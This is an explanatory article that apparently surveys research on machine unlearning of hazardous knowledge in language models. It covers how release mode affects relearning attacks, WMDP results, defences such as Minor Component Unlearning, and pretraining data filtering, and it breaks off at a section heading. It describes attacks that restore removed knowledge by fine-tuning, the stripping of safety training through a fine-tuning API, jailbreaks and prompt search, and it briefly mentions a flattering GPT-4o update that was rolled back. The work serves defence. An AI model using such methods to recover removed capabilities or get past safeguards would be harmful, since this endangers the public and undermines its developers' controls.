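# How release mode determines the value of robust unlearning for frontier models

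## Unlearning and the three ways a model is released

Machine unlearning is any method meant to leave an AI model without some chosen knowledge while the model keeps the rest. Most unlearning is post-hoc, meaning developers apply it to a model that has already learned that knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers wondered how a company could honour such a request after training a model on the data. AI safety researchers later applied the idea to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

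In the safety case, the developer has to worry about hostile outsiders as well as ordinary users. The attacks outsiders can try depend on the model's release mode, meaning whether the developer lets them download its weights, fine-tune it on the provider's servers, or only send it prompts.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights determine which words the model predicts will come next in a text. They also contain whatever the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, puts them at the centre of the debate about openness.

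Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or specialise in tax law. Sending the model a prompt, unlike pretraining or fine-tuning, does not change the weights.

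Developers cannot find a fact in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the only clean way to rid a model of some documents is to take them out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but for a large model it usually costs far too much. Even a retrained model can generalise from the remaining data and produce something close to what the developer left out.

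### Removal and suppression

Post-hoc unlearning tries to get the same result cheaply. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the goal as an optimisation problem. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the ideal model, the one retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning should find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two output distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution the method can reach.

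Developers rarely have $p^*$ to compare against, so they work from a forget set, which is text whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which is text on which performance must not drop. A typical method trains the model to minimise $\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The simplest $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Minimising that alone tends to wreck the model.

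For privacy requests, the forget set is a known list of training examples. Hazardous knowledge is harder to define. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) notes that in this case the forget and retain sets are curated samples of unwanted and wanted capabilities, which need not match anything in the original training data. The developer hopes that training on these samples will remove the whole hazardous subject.

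Unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it, so that the model stops showing the knowledge, by at least some measures, but still has it in its weights. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how researchers trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books and showed that the probability of Potter-related text fell. Other researchers then found that the model could still answer Potter trivia. If the training had removed the knowledge, anyone who wanted trivia answers would have had to teach the model the plots again, as if it had never read the books.

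The formula above does not distinguish the two cases because $D$ compares only outputs. A model that keeps every plot point in its weights but never outputs one would score perfectly. Robust unlearning, the stricter standard, means removing knowledge so that regaining it takes nearly as much data and compute as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Much of what researchers call unlearning seems to leave the knowledge in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces the effect of existing methods to neurons that hide the target knowledge without removing it. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which appears to study classifiers rather than language models, some methods cut accuracy on the forgotten material to 0%, but the experimenters could still restore it in full.

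Suppression may not always be a failure. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim at removal or only at suppression. They suggest that suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers, whereas a legal duty to delete data may require removal.

### WMDP, the usual test

To measure any of this for dangerous subjects, researchers need questions that track hazardous knowledge without spreading it. Most of the field now uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The peer-reviewed version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (the Center for AI Safety's web page for the benchmark gives 4,157). Experts wrote questions about topics close to the dangerous material or leading up to it, and left out anything they judged sensitive.

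Li and colleagues checked whether the proxy was sound by privately testing models on 122 biology questions withheld because reviewers considered them too sensitive to publish. Scores on these questions were close to scores on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Each question has four options, and the tester takes the letter the model rates most probable as its answer. A model without the relevant knowledge will be right about one time in four, so 25% is the natural target for unlearning. A score of zero would mean that the model still contains information about which answers are right, since it could not otherwise avoid them all.

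In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues applied a method called CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The published version presents RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method from the same family. For CUT, they used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the forget sets and Wikitext, a collection of general text, as the retain set. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

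| Zephyr-7B | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| After LLMU, an older method | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

The LLMU row shows why a WMDP score should be read alongside measures of general ability. LLMU lowered the general knowledge score by 13 points and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, yet removed little of the knowledge it targeted. CUT did far better, although it also removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this set-up, with WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

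But a score near 25% does not prove that the knowledge is gone. CUT and RMU disrupt the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, when the text is hazardous, and keep them steady when it is not. A model whose activations are disrupted by virology questions will guess at the answers, as will a model that never learned virology, so both score about the same. The Center for AI Safety describes the method as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether, but Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression.

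Li and colleagues were aware of the gap and ran two further checks. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, but extracted nothing from the unlearned version after 2,500. This search is decent evidence that unlearning holds up against an attacker who can only send prompts, though it covered only one question from each of two subjects. The unlearned model also replied in gibberish, which a model that simply lacked the knowledge would not usually do.

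Neither check involved training the unlearned model further. Li and colleagues excluded such relearning from their threat model, arguing that a provider who keeps the weights can always apply unlearning again just before serving the model. That argument does not apply to models with public weights, and they said their work did not address relearning there.

### Three release modes

The paper that introduced the field's benchmark already treated release modes differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes finer distinctions, ranging from use through an app to API access, fine-tuning through the provider (GPT-5 is its example), and weights that anyone can download (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1). For unlearning, app access and plain API access are nearly equivalent, because outsiders can send prompts but can't change the weights. That leaves three modes: prompt-only access, fine-tuning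 through the provider, and downloadable weights.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and change them. The model may still not be open source, since the developer can keep the training code and data private and attach a restrictive licence. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters and gives outsiders access to the model through its service. Some of these providers also offer a fine-tuning API, where customers send training data and the provider trains and hosts the changed model.

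| | Open weights | Closed weights, with a fine-tuning API | Closed weights, prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders send prompts? | Yes, on their own machines | Yes, through the provider | Yes, through the provider |
| Can they change the weights? | Yes, in any way they like | Only by sending data for the provider to train on | No |
| Can they switch off filters? | Yes | No | No |
| Can they keep a copy? | Yes | No | No |
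| Can the provider watch use? | No | Yes, including the training data | Yes |
| Can the provider patch the model? | Only in a new release, which leaves old copies as they were | Yes | Yes |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The filters in the third row are separate programs that a provider runs on its own servers to screen prompts and answers for signs of misuse. A developer can ship filters with open weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, a user who runs the model at home can trivially disable them. The last two rows also depend on who holds the model. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

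The middle column is awkward because a customer of a fine-tuning API can change the weights without seeing them, within limits the provider sets. Those limits have failed before. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a closed model through its own fine-tuning API, and adds that doing this is far cheaper when the weights are public.

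Many companies host open-weight models and offer to fine-tune them for customers. The service resembles a closed one, and the host may screen what customers send. It still counts as open weights, because a customer the host turns away can download the same weights and fine-tune them alone. A closed model likewise becomes an open one for anyone who steals its weights.

A provider can use several release modes for one model by giving vetted customers more access than the public. Li and colleagues proposed serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A provider could also restrict fine-tuning to approved customers. The protection then depends on how well the provider vets them. The release mode can also change over time. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which a developer offers limited access (possibly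 through a fine-tuning API) while it watches for problems, and publishes the weights later.

Release mode matters for unlearning because of relearning attacks, in which someone trains an unlearned model a little further, on related or even unrelated data, and the removed knowledge comes back. The attacker has to change the weights. Anyone can do that when the weights are open, a customer of a fine-tuning API can try it with whatever data the provider accepts, and someone who can only send prompts cannot try it at all.

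The same fine-tuning attack therefore has different implications for each release mode. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could carry it out the same day. No outsider can carry it out on a model that accepts only prompts, but its success in experiments may still indicate that the knowledge remains in the weights, where another technique might reach it. It is harder to judge how serious that risk is and how much protection a provider gains by controlling fine-tuning. Both depend on how little training the attacks need.

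## How relearning attacks recover removed knowledge

In experiments since 2024, relearning attacks have usually needed only a few hundred short training questions to restore most of what unlearning seemed to remove. Some attacks work with text that contains none of the missing facts. These attacks succeed partly because unlearning methods mostly train a model to behave as if it had forgotten.

### What the main methods train the model to do

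The common post-hoc methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$. Gradient ascent uses the reversed training loss. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

over the forget set $D_f$, so the texts in that set become less and less probable.

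Since this loss also depends only on the model's outputs, a model can lower it by changing just the last steps that turn a fact into words. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a model on purpose. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people while holding the second half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays with gradient ascent plus a retain loss. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged.

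Gradient ascent tends to wreck the model because it has no stopping point. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing on texts that are already very improbable and, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, point out, often drives the model too far from the original. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a way of training chatbots on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, and treats each forget-set text as a dispreferred answer with no preferred partner:

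$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how early the gradient starts to shrink. The gradient for each text is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less probable than it was in the original model, so training hardly changes the weights behind a text once it is improbable enough. NPO therefore does less damage to everything else than gradient ascent does, but it pushes in the same direction and can leave facts in place in the same way.

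RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, works on the activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

$h(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads token $t$ (a word or part of one), $u$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets the size of the target. Training moves the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive and produce noise. But this loss depends only on the weights up to the chosen layer, so it can't remove anything that later layers store.

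### Telling recovery from new teaching

One test for leftover knowledge is to train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and count the steps until it scores well again. But the training data contains the answers, so the model may be learning them again, and Deeb and Roger explain that nobody knows how few steps would prove that the knowledge was still there.

Their own test starts from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing well, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been the other year, the original model would have ended up with different weights. After real removal, the weights should no longer depend on it. If $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights, removal means

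$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. None of the three losses above contains this term. Deeb and Roger don't calculate it directly either, but use an attack to estimate whether it is large.

Researchers collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another and unlearn all of them from a model. They then train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The training facts do not reveal the test answers, so any real gain in test accuracy has to come from knowledge still in the weights. The idea is that unlearning teaches the model a general tendency to suppress a kind of fact, and that training it to stop suppressing some of them makes it stop suppressing the others.

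Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be removed were the years of 20th-century events, random birthdays, and the answers to questions from MMLU and from WMDP, with overlapping WMDP items taken out. Each attack trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. Unlearning used plain text, while the attacks and tests used multiple-choice questions.

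For knowledge from pretraining, the attacked models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with every unlearning method tested. For this comparison, the original model was also trained on the four fifths. The 88% figure applies to unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, but stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the event years until retain accuracy fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates. After a wider search for good training settings, they also recovered knowledge from a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning.

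The 88% may slightly overstate what a real attacker would recover, because Deeb and Roger reported the result from the learning rate and stopping point that scored best on the held-out facts. An attacker without the answers could not choose them that way. Each accuracy also has a sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither problem is big enough to change the conclusion.

The attack was much weaker on the random birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU still failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was under 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that unlearning can actually reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, experiments that teach a model facts and then unlearn them, which supply much of the field's evidence, overstate how robust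 unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

### A score for recovery

Deeb and Roger's rate is the attacked model's accuracy divided by the original's. On a four-option test this ratio does not start from zero. A model that only guesses scores 25%, which is already 38% of an original score of 65%. It is more informative to ask how much of the drop the attack reversed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after relearning} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}$$

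Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 60% after a relearning attack. The attack restored 30 of the 35 percentage points that unlearning removed, so recovery is $(60 - 30)/(65 - 30)$, or 0.86. Simply dividing the final score by the original would give 60/65, or 92%. When Deeb and Roger attacked the model with the frozen layers, its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays rose from 35% to 83%, a recovery of 0.76.

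The formula becomes unstable when unlearning has barely lowered the score, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also doesn't separate knowledge that was in the weights from knowledge in the attacker's data, so it is most informative when that data contains no answers.

### Attacks with harmless text

The attacker in Deeb and Roger's test has most of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning on public background text can be enough to recover removed knowledge, and called this benign relearning. Their attacker works through open weights or a fine-tuning API. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

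In the WMDP experiment, researchers applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B and picked 15 questions it could no longer answer. They had a GPT model turn public articles related to those questions into paragraphs of general background, and made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. After training on this text, the model had to answer 70 WMDP questions without the four answer options. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the original model averaged 5.92.

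| Unlearning method | Grade after unlearning | Grade after relearning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

These recoveries probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The grade measures how relevant an answer is to the question. An unlearned model often writes gibberish, and training on almost any sensible text might teach it to write coherent sentences again. That would raise the grade even if the sentences were factually wrong.

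Their other experiments avoid this problem by checking for exact words. One used TOFU, a set of questions about made-up authors that a model is trained on and then made to unlearn. Hu and colleagues trained an unlearned Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on questions that left out one book by each author, and checked whether it would name that book. It did so more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. In another experiment, they unlearned Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B and then trained it on Potter passages that didn't contain "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to answer "Hermione Granger" again. Nobody could work out that name from those passages, so it must have remained in the model after unlearning.

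### The subject of the training text and its form

Hu and colleagues thought that related text recovers forgotten material because the two are correlated. If so, unrelated text should recover much less, but its effect seems to depend on the unlearning method.

In October 2025, Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They grouped the methods into those that push the model's predictions away from the original's (such as NPO), those that scramble activations (such as RMU), and those that train the model to refuse or to answer that it doesn't know. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either part of the forget set or unrelated tasks. Methods like NPO were generally more robust to fine-tuning on forget-set data, whereas methods like RMU were more robust to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

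The choice of attack can therefore decide which method looks robust. A customer who fine-tunes an NPO-unlearned model for a harmless purpose could accidentally restore the removed knowledge, whereas RMU is relatively weak against someone who already has a sample of the hazardous text. NPO's better results may also be partly due to the damage it does. Fan and colleagues found that similar methods often over-forget and can leave models unable to write coherent answers to questions about the forgotten subject, which multiple-choice scores don't reveal.

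In their results, resistance to jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards, correlated more strongly with resistance to training on forget-set data than with resistance to unrelated training. A relearning test may therefore give some evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks, even if outsiders can only prompt it.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues questioned whether the subject of the training text matters much. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had ranked training texts by how closely they related to the forgotten material, and the closer texts recovered more of it. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of text differed in size. Since BLUR trained for one pass through each set, the larger sets gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

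They ran the comparison again with the same number of training steps for every set and took the best score each set reached during training. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, passages of "Lorem ipsum", a dummy Latin filler text, recovered about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

What mattered more, they argue, was whether the training sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones. To test this, they took a Llama-2-7b-chat model that knew TOFU's 200 authors and unlearned ten of them. The attack had to recover the authors' full names. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of authors the model was supposed to remember. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form as

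$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other. The questions about other authors' names averaged 0.45 against the target questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Training on the sentences with the matching form recovered more under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, training on the same authors never recovered a name, while a few updates on other people's names did. This is surprising because the same-author set reveals far more. One of its questions asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer repeats his full name next to the city that the target question uses to identify him.

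This fits Deeb and Roger's explanation. If unlearning had taught the model not to answer questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…", then practice at answering such questions would undo that, even if they were about other authors. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, which made benign relearning much less effective in their experiments. However, TOFU makes an effect of form easier to find, because its questions follow templates and its facts are planted. Counting character edits is also a crude way to measure syntax.

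### Why relearning is so quick, and a possible defence

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations. When Llama-3.1-8B processes the forget set, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which the paper calls dominant components, and only a little along the rest, which it calls minor components. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor components.

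Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive how much an attack of $T$ steps recovers along component $k$:

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along component $k$, and $c$ is a constant. By the time an attack has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Existing methods have most of their effect along high-variance components, where an attacker can undo it fastest.

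Their defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They used Deeb and Roger's attack on deduplicated WMDP questions to test MCU alone and with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the training updates. They also tried MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of the model's inner layers away from its original direction. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

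| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, unlearned → relearned | Recovery | Biology, unlearned → relearned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 0.90 | 26.7% → 49.8% | 0.62 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 0.87 | 28.0% → 48.7% | 0.58 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 0.76 | 27.9% → 47.6% | 0.55 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 0.45 | 32.2% → 39.5% | 0.23 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 0.45 | 22.1% → 29.7% | 0.18 |
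| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 0.18 | 22.8% → 26.4% | 0.09 |

The last row shows a big improvement on the 2024 results. The attacked model scored barely better than guessing on biology, and the unlearning lowered general knowledge on MMLU by less than one point. Plain RMU lowered it by 12 points or more in the same experiments.

MCU accounts for only part of the robustness. On its own it hardly changed RMU's result, and MLP Breaking with CIR was already fairly robust without it. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the unlearned and relearned scores, which MCU cut from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. About half of that reduction comes from a higher starting score, because the model without MCU began at 20.2%, below chance. The score after the attack, which matters more, fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left the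 attacked model at 37.6%, so it does seem to matter which directions the method avoids, as they argue.

It is less clear how well MCU would withstand a determined attacker. According to the formula, minor components recover slowly, which gives some protection against a short attack but less against a long one. Xiao and colleagues argue that longer training would not help the attacker much, because related texts change the minor components in different directions and the changes cancel out. Their argument relies on a linear approximation of how the model learns, and they leave jailbreaks for later work.

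### BLADE and the limits of ordinary scores

A method can do very well on the usual tests and still fail under relearning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, August 2026) trains the model to be uncertain about each word of the forget set. Once the model is uncertain enough about a word, the method stops increasing that uncertainty. Before each forgetting step, it also repairs any damage to performance on the retain set.

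In tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, the unlearning method BLADE outperformed other methods on most benchmarks. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, it scored between 0.80 and 0.81 on a scale that combines general usefulness with how thoroughly the model has forgotten. The best competing method, PDU, scored between 0.69 and 0.80. Jailbreak templates extracted forgotten answers from BLADE models in fewer than 3% of attempts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for a single pass, BLADE's score fell by 69% on average, and PDU's by 61%.

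This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's because the attack trained the model on the test answers, so some of the fall is due to ordinary learning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran the attack only once in each setting.

There are better reasons to doubt that BLADE removes knowledge. TOFU includes a "gold" model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and it scored only 0.66 to 0.68 on the combined scale, well below BLADE. When the forget set was 1% of the data, the gold model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.166, because a model can give plausible answers some probability without having been trained on them. BLADE gave them 0.002. A model that had never learned the answers would not avoid them this consistently, just as it would not score zero on WMDP. BLADE also does all its unlearning in LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights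 frozen, so switching the matrices off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention as a convenience.

### A model that never saw the material

Any model can learn almost anything with enough data, so a successful attack is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge survived unlearning. A fair comparison runs the same attack on a model that was never trained on the material. If both models end up with the same score, the unlearned model gained no advantage from its earlier training on the material.

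Deeb and Roger ran this control for the random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The model with the frozen layers reached 83% under the same kind of attack. The set-ups differed a little, but most of the 52-point gap must come from knowledge that unlearning left in the weights.

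A control model that was never trained on the subject matters most when testing the better defences. Xiao and colleagues' best model scored 31.6% on cybersecurity after the attack. That score could reflect leftover knowledge, or it could be what any model without that knowledge would score after training on several hundred questions about the field. Running the same attack on the control would distinguish the two. It would also measure how much data and compute it takes to teach the subject from scratch, which is the benchmark that defines robust unlearning.

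Even with a control, a successful attack is usually stronger evidence than a failed one. An attack that recovers independent facts shows that the knowledge was still there, but when an attack fails, the knowledge may be gone or a different attack may have recovered it. Deeb and Roger expect that their test would miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network. The test also can't measure skills such as coding, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

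None of these studies tested a frontier model. The models they name have between about one and nine billion parameters, and it is unclear whether removed knowledge would be harder or easier to recover from a much larger one. The tests are also proxies, since recovering a WMDP score or the name of an invented novelist does not show that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

All of these attacks also targeted models that had learned the material before researchers tried to remove it. For knowledge from pretraining, the control that never learned the material is the "gold standard" model, which is expensive because it must be retrained from scratch. Researchers who filter the material out of pretraining data produce such a model anyway.

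## Removal methods that resist relearning, and what they cost

The methods that best resist relearning either keep the knowledge from spreading through the weights during training or rebuild the weights afterwards. A developer has to plan the first kind before pretraining starts. The second kind works on a finished model but requires repeating a large part of its training.

### Filtering the pretraining data

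The simplest approach is to remove documents about the unwanted subject from the pretraining data, then train as usual. Finding them is the hard part, because a pretraining dataset contains at least hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage filter to reduce the compute needed for the search.

In the first stage, a language model drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A text search then checked every pretraining document for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier rejected any remaining documents that it scored as too close to the subject. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model.

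O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For their strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

Always picking the longest option gives 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a score above the 25% expected by chance may reflect test-taking tricks as well as knowledge. They therefore removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. Scores on general tests outside biology did not visibly drop.

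The relearning attack trained the models on WMDP's biology documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikitext text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations for hazardous text. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains the filtered models' advantage. They could make that advantage disappear in short attacks of 293 updates.

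Ten thousand steps is not much of a barrier by itself. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, noting that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, so an attacker who only needs relevant documents might spend far less. They leave open how hard it would be to assemble data that could teach a filtered model something truly dangerous.

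### What a filter throws away

Filtering takes little compute, but it also removes good text by mistake, and O'Brien and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much. In the last stage of training, which uses more instructional and specialised text, the keyword search alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keyword search had flagged.

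The classifier also makes many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags should have been flagged. Training on the filtered data also had to repeat a little text to reach 550 billion tokens. Losing text to the filter hardly matters when text is plentiful, but a developer already short of good scientific writing would notice it.

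A developer can keep more text by setting a higher threshold for removal, but this risks leaving more of the knowledge in. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

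At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop. The effect is modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. They did not test fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show whether the reduction would last.

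Chen and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell a good filter from a bad one before training. Of the six classifiers they compared, the most accurate on synthetic test documents was the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. They combined it with a cheaper classifier, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained without filtering. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

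Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents is one way to lose less good text. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, and aimed to preserve biology. One variant leaves the medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

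For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was less than one 7,000th of the compute used to train it when medical tokens were replaced with the placeholder, and about a thirtieth when whole documents were removed. A measure based on predicting medical tokens favours a method that removes them from training, but two medical exams help address this, because the largest filtered models scored around chance on both. Rathi and Radford also found filtering ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

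*DETER* (2026) filters medical documents out of ordinary pretraining and uses them instead to suppress the model's medical knowledge. The suppression also weakens the model's knowledge of biology. Limiting it to medical tokens reduces this side effect, but also reduces the resistance to fine-tuning. The experiments used models of up to about one billion parameters, trained with a single random seed, and measured recovery only by how well the fine-tuned models predicted medical papers.

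### Distilling an unlearned model

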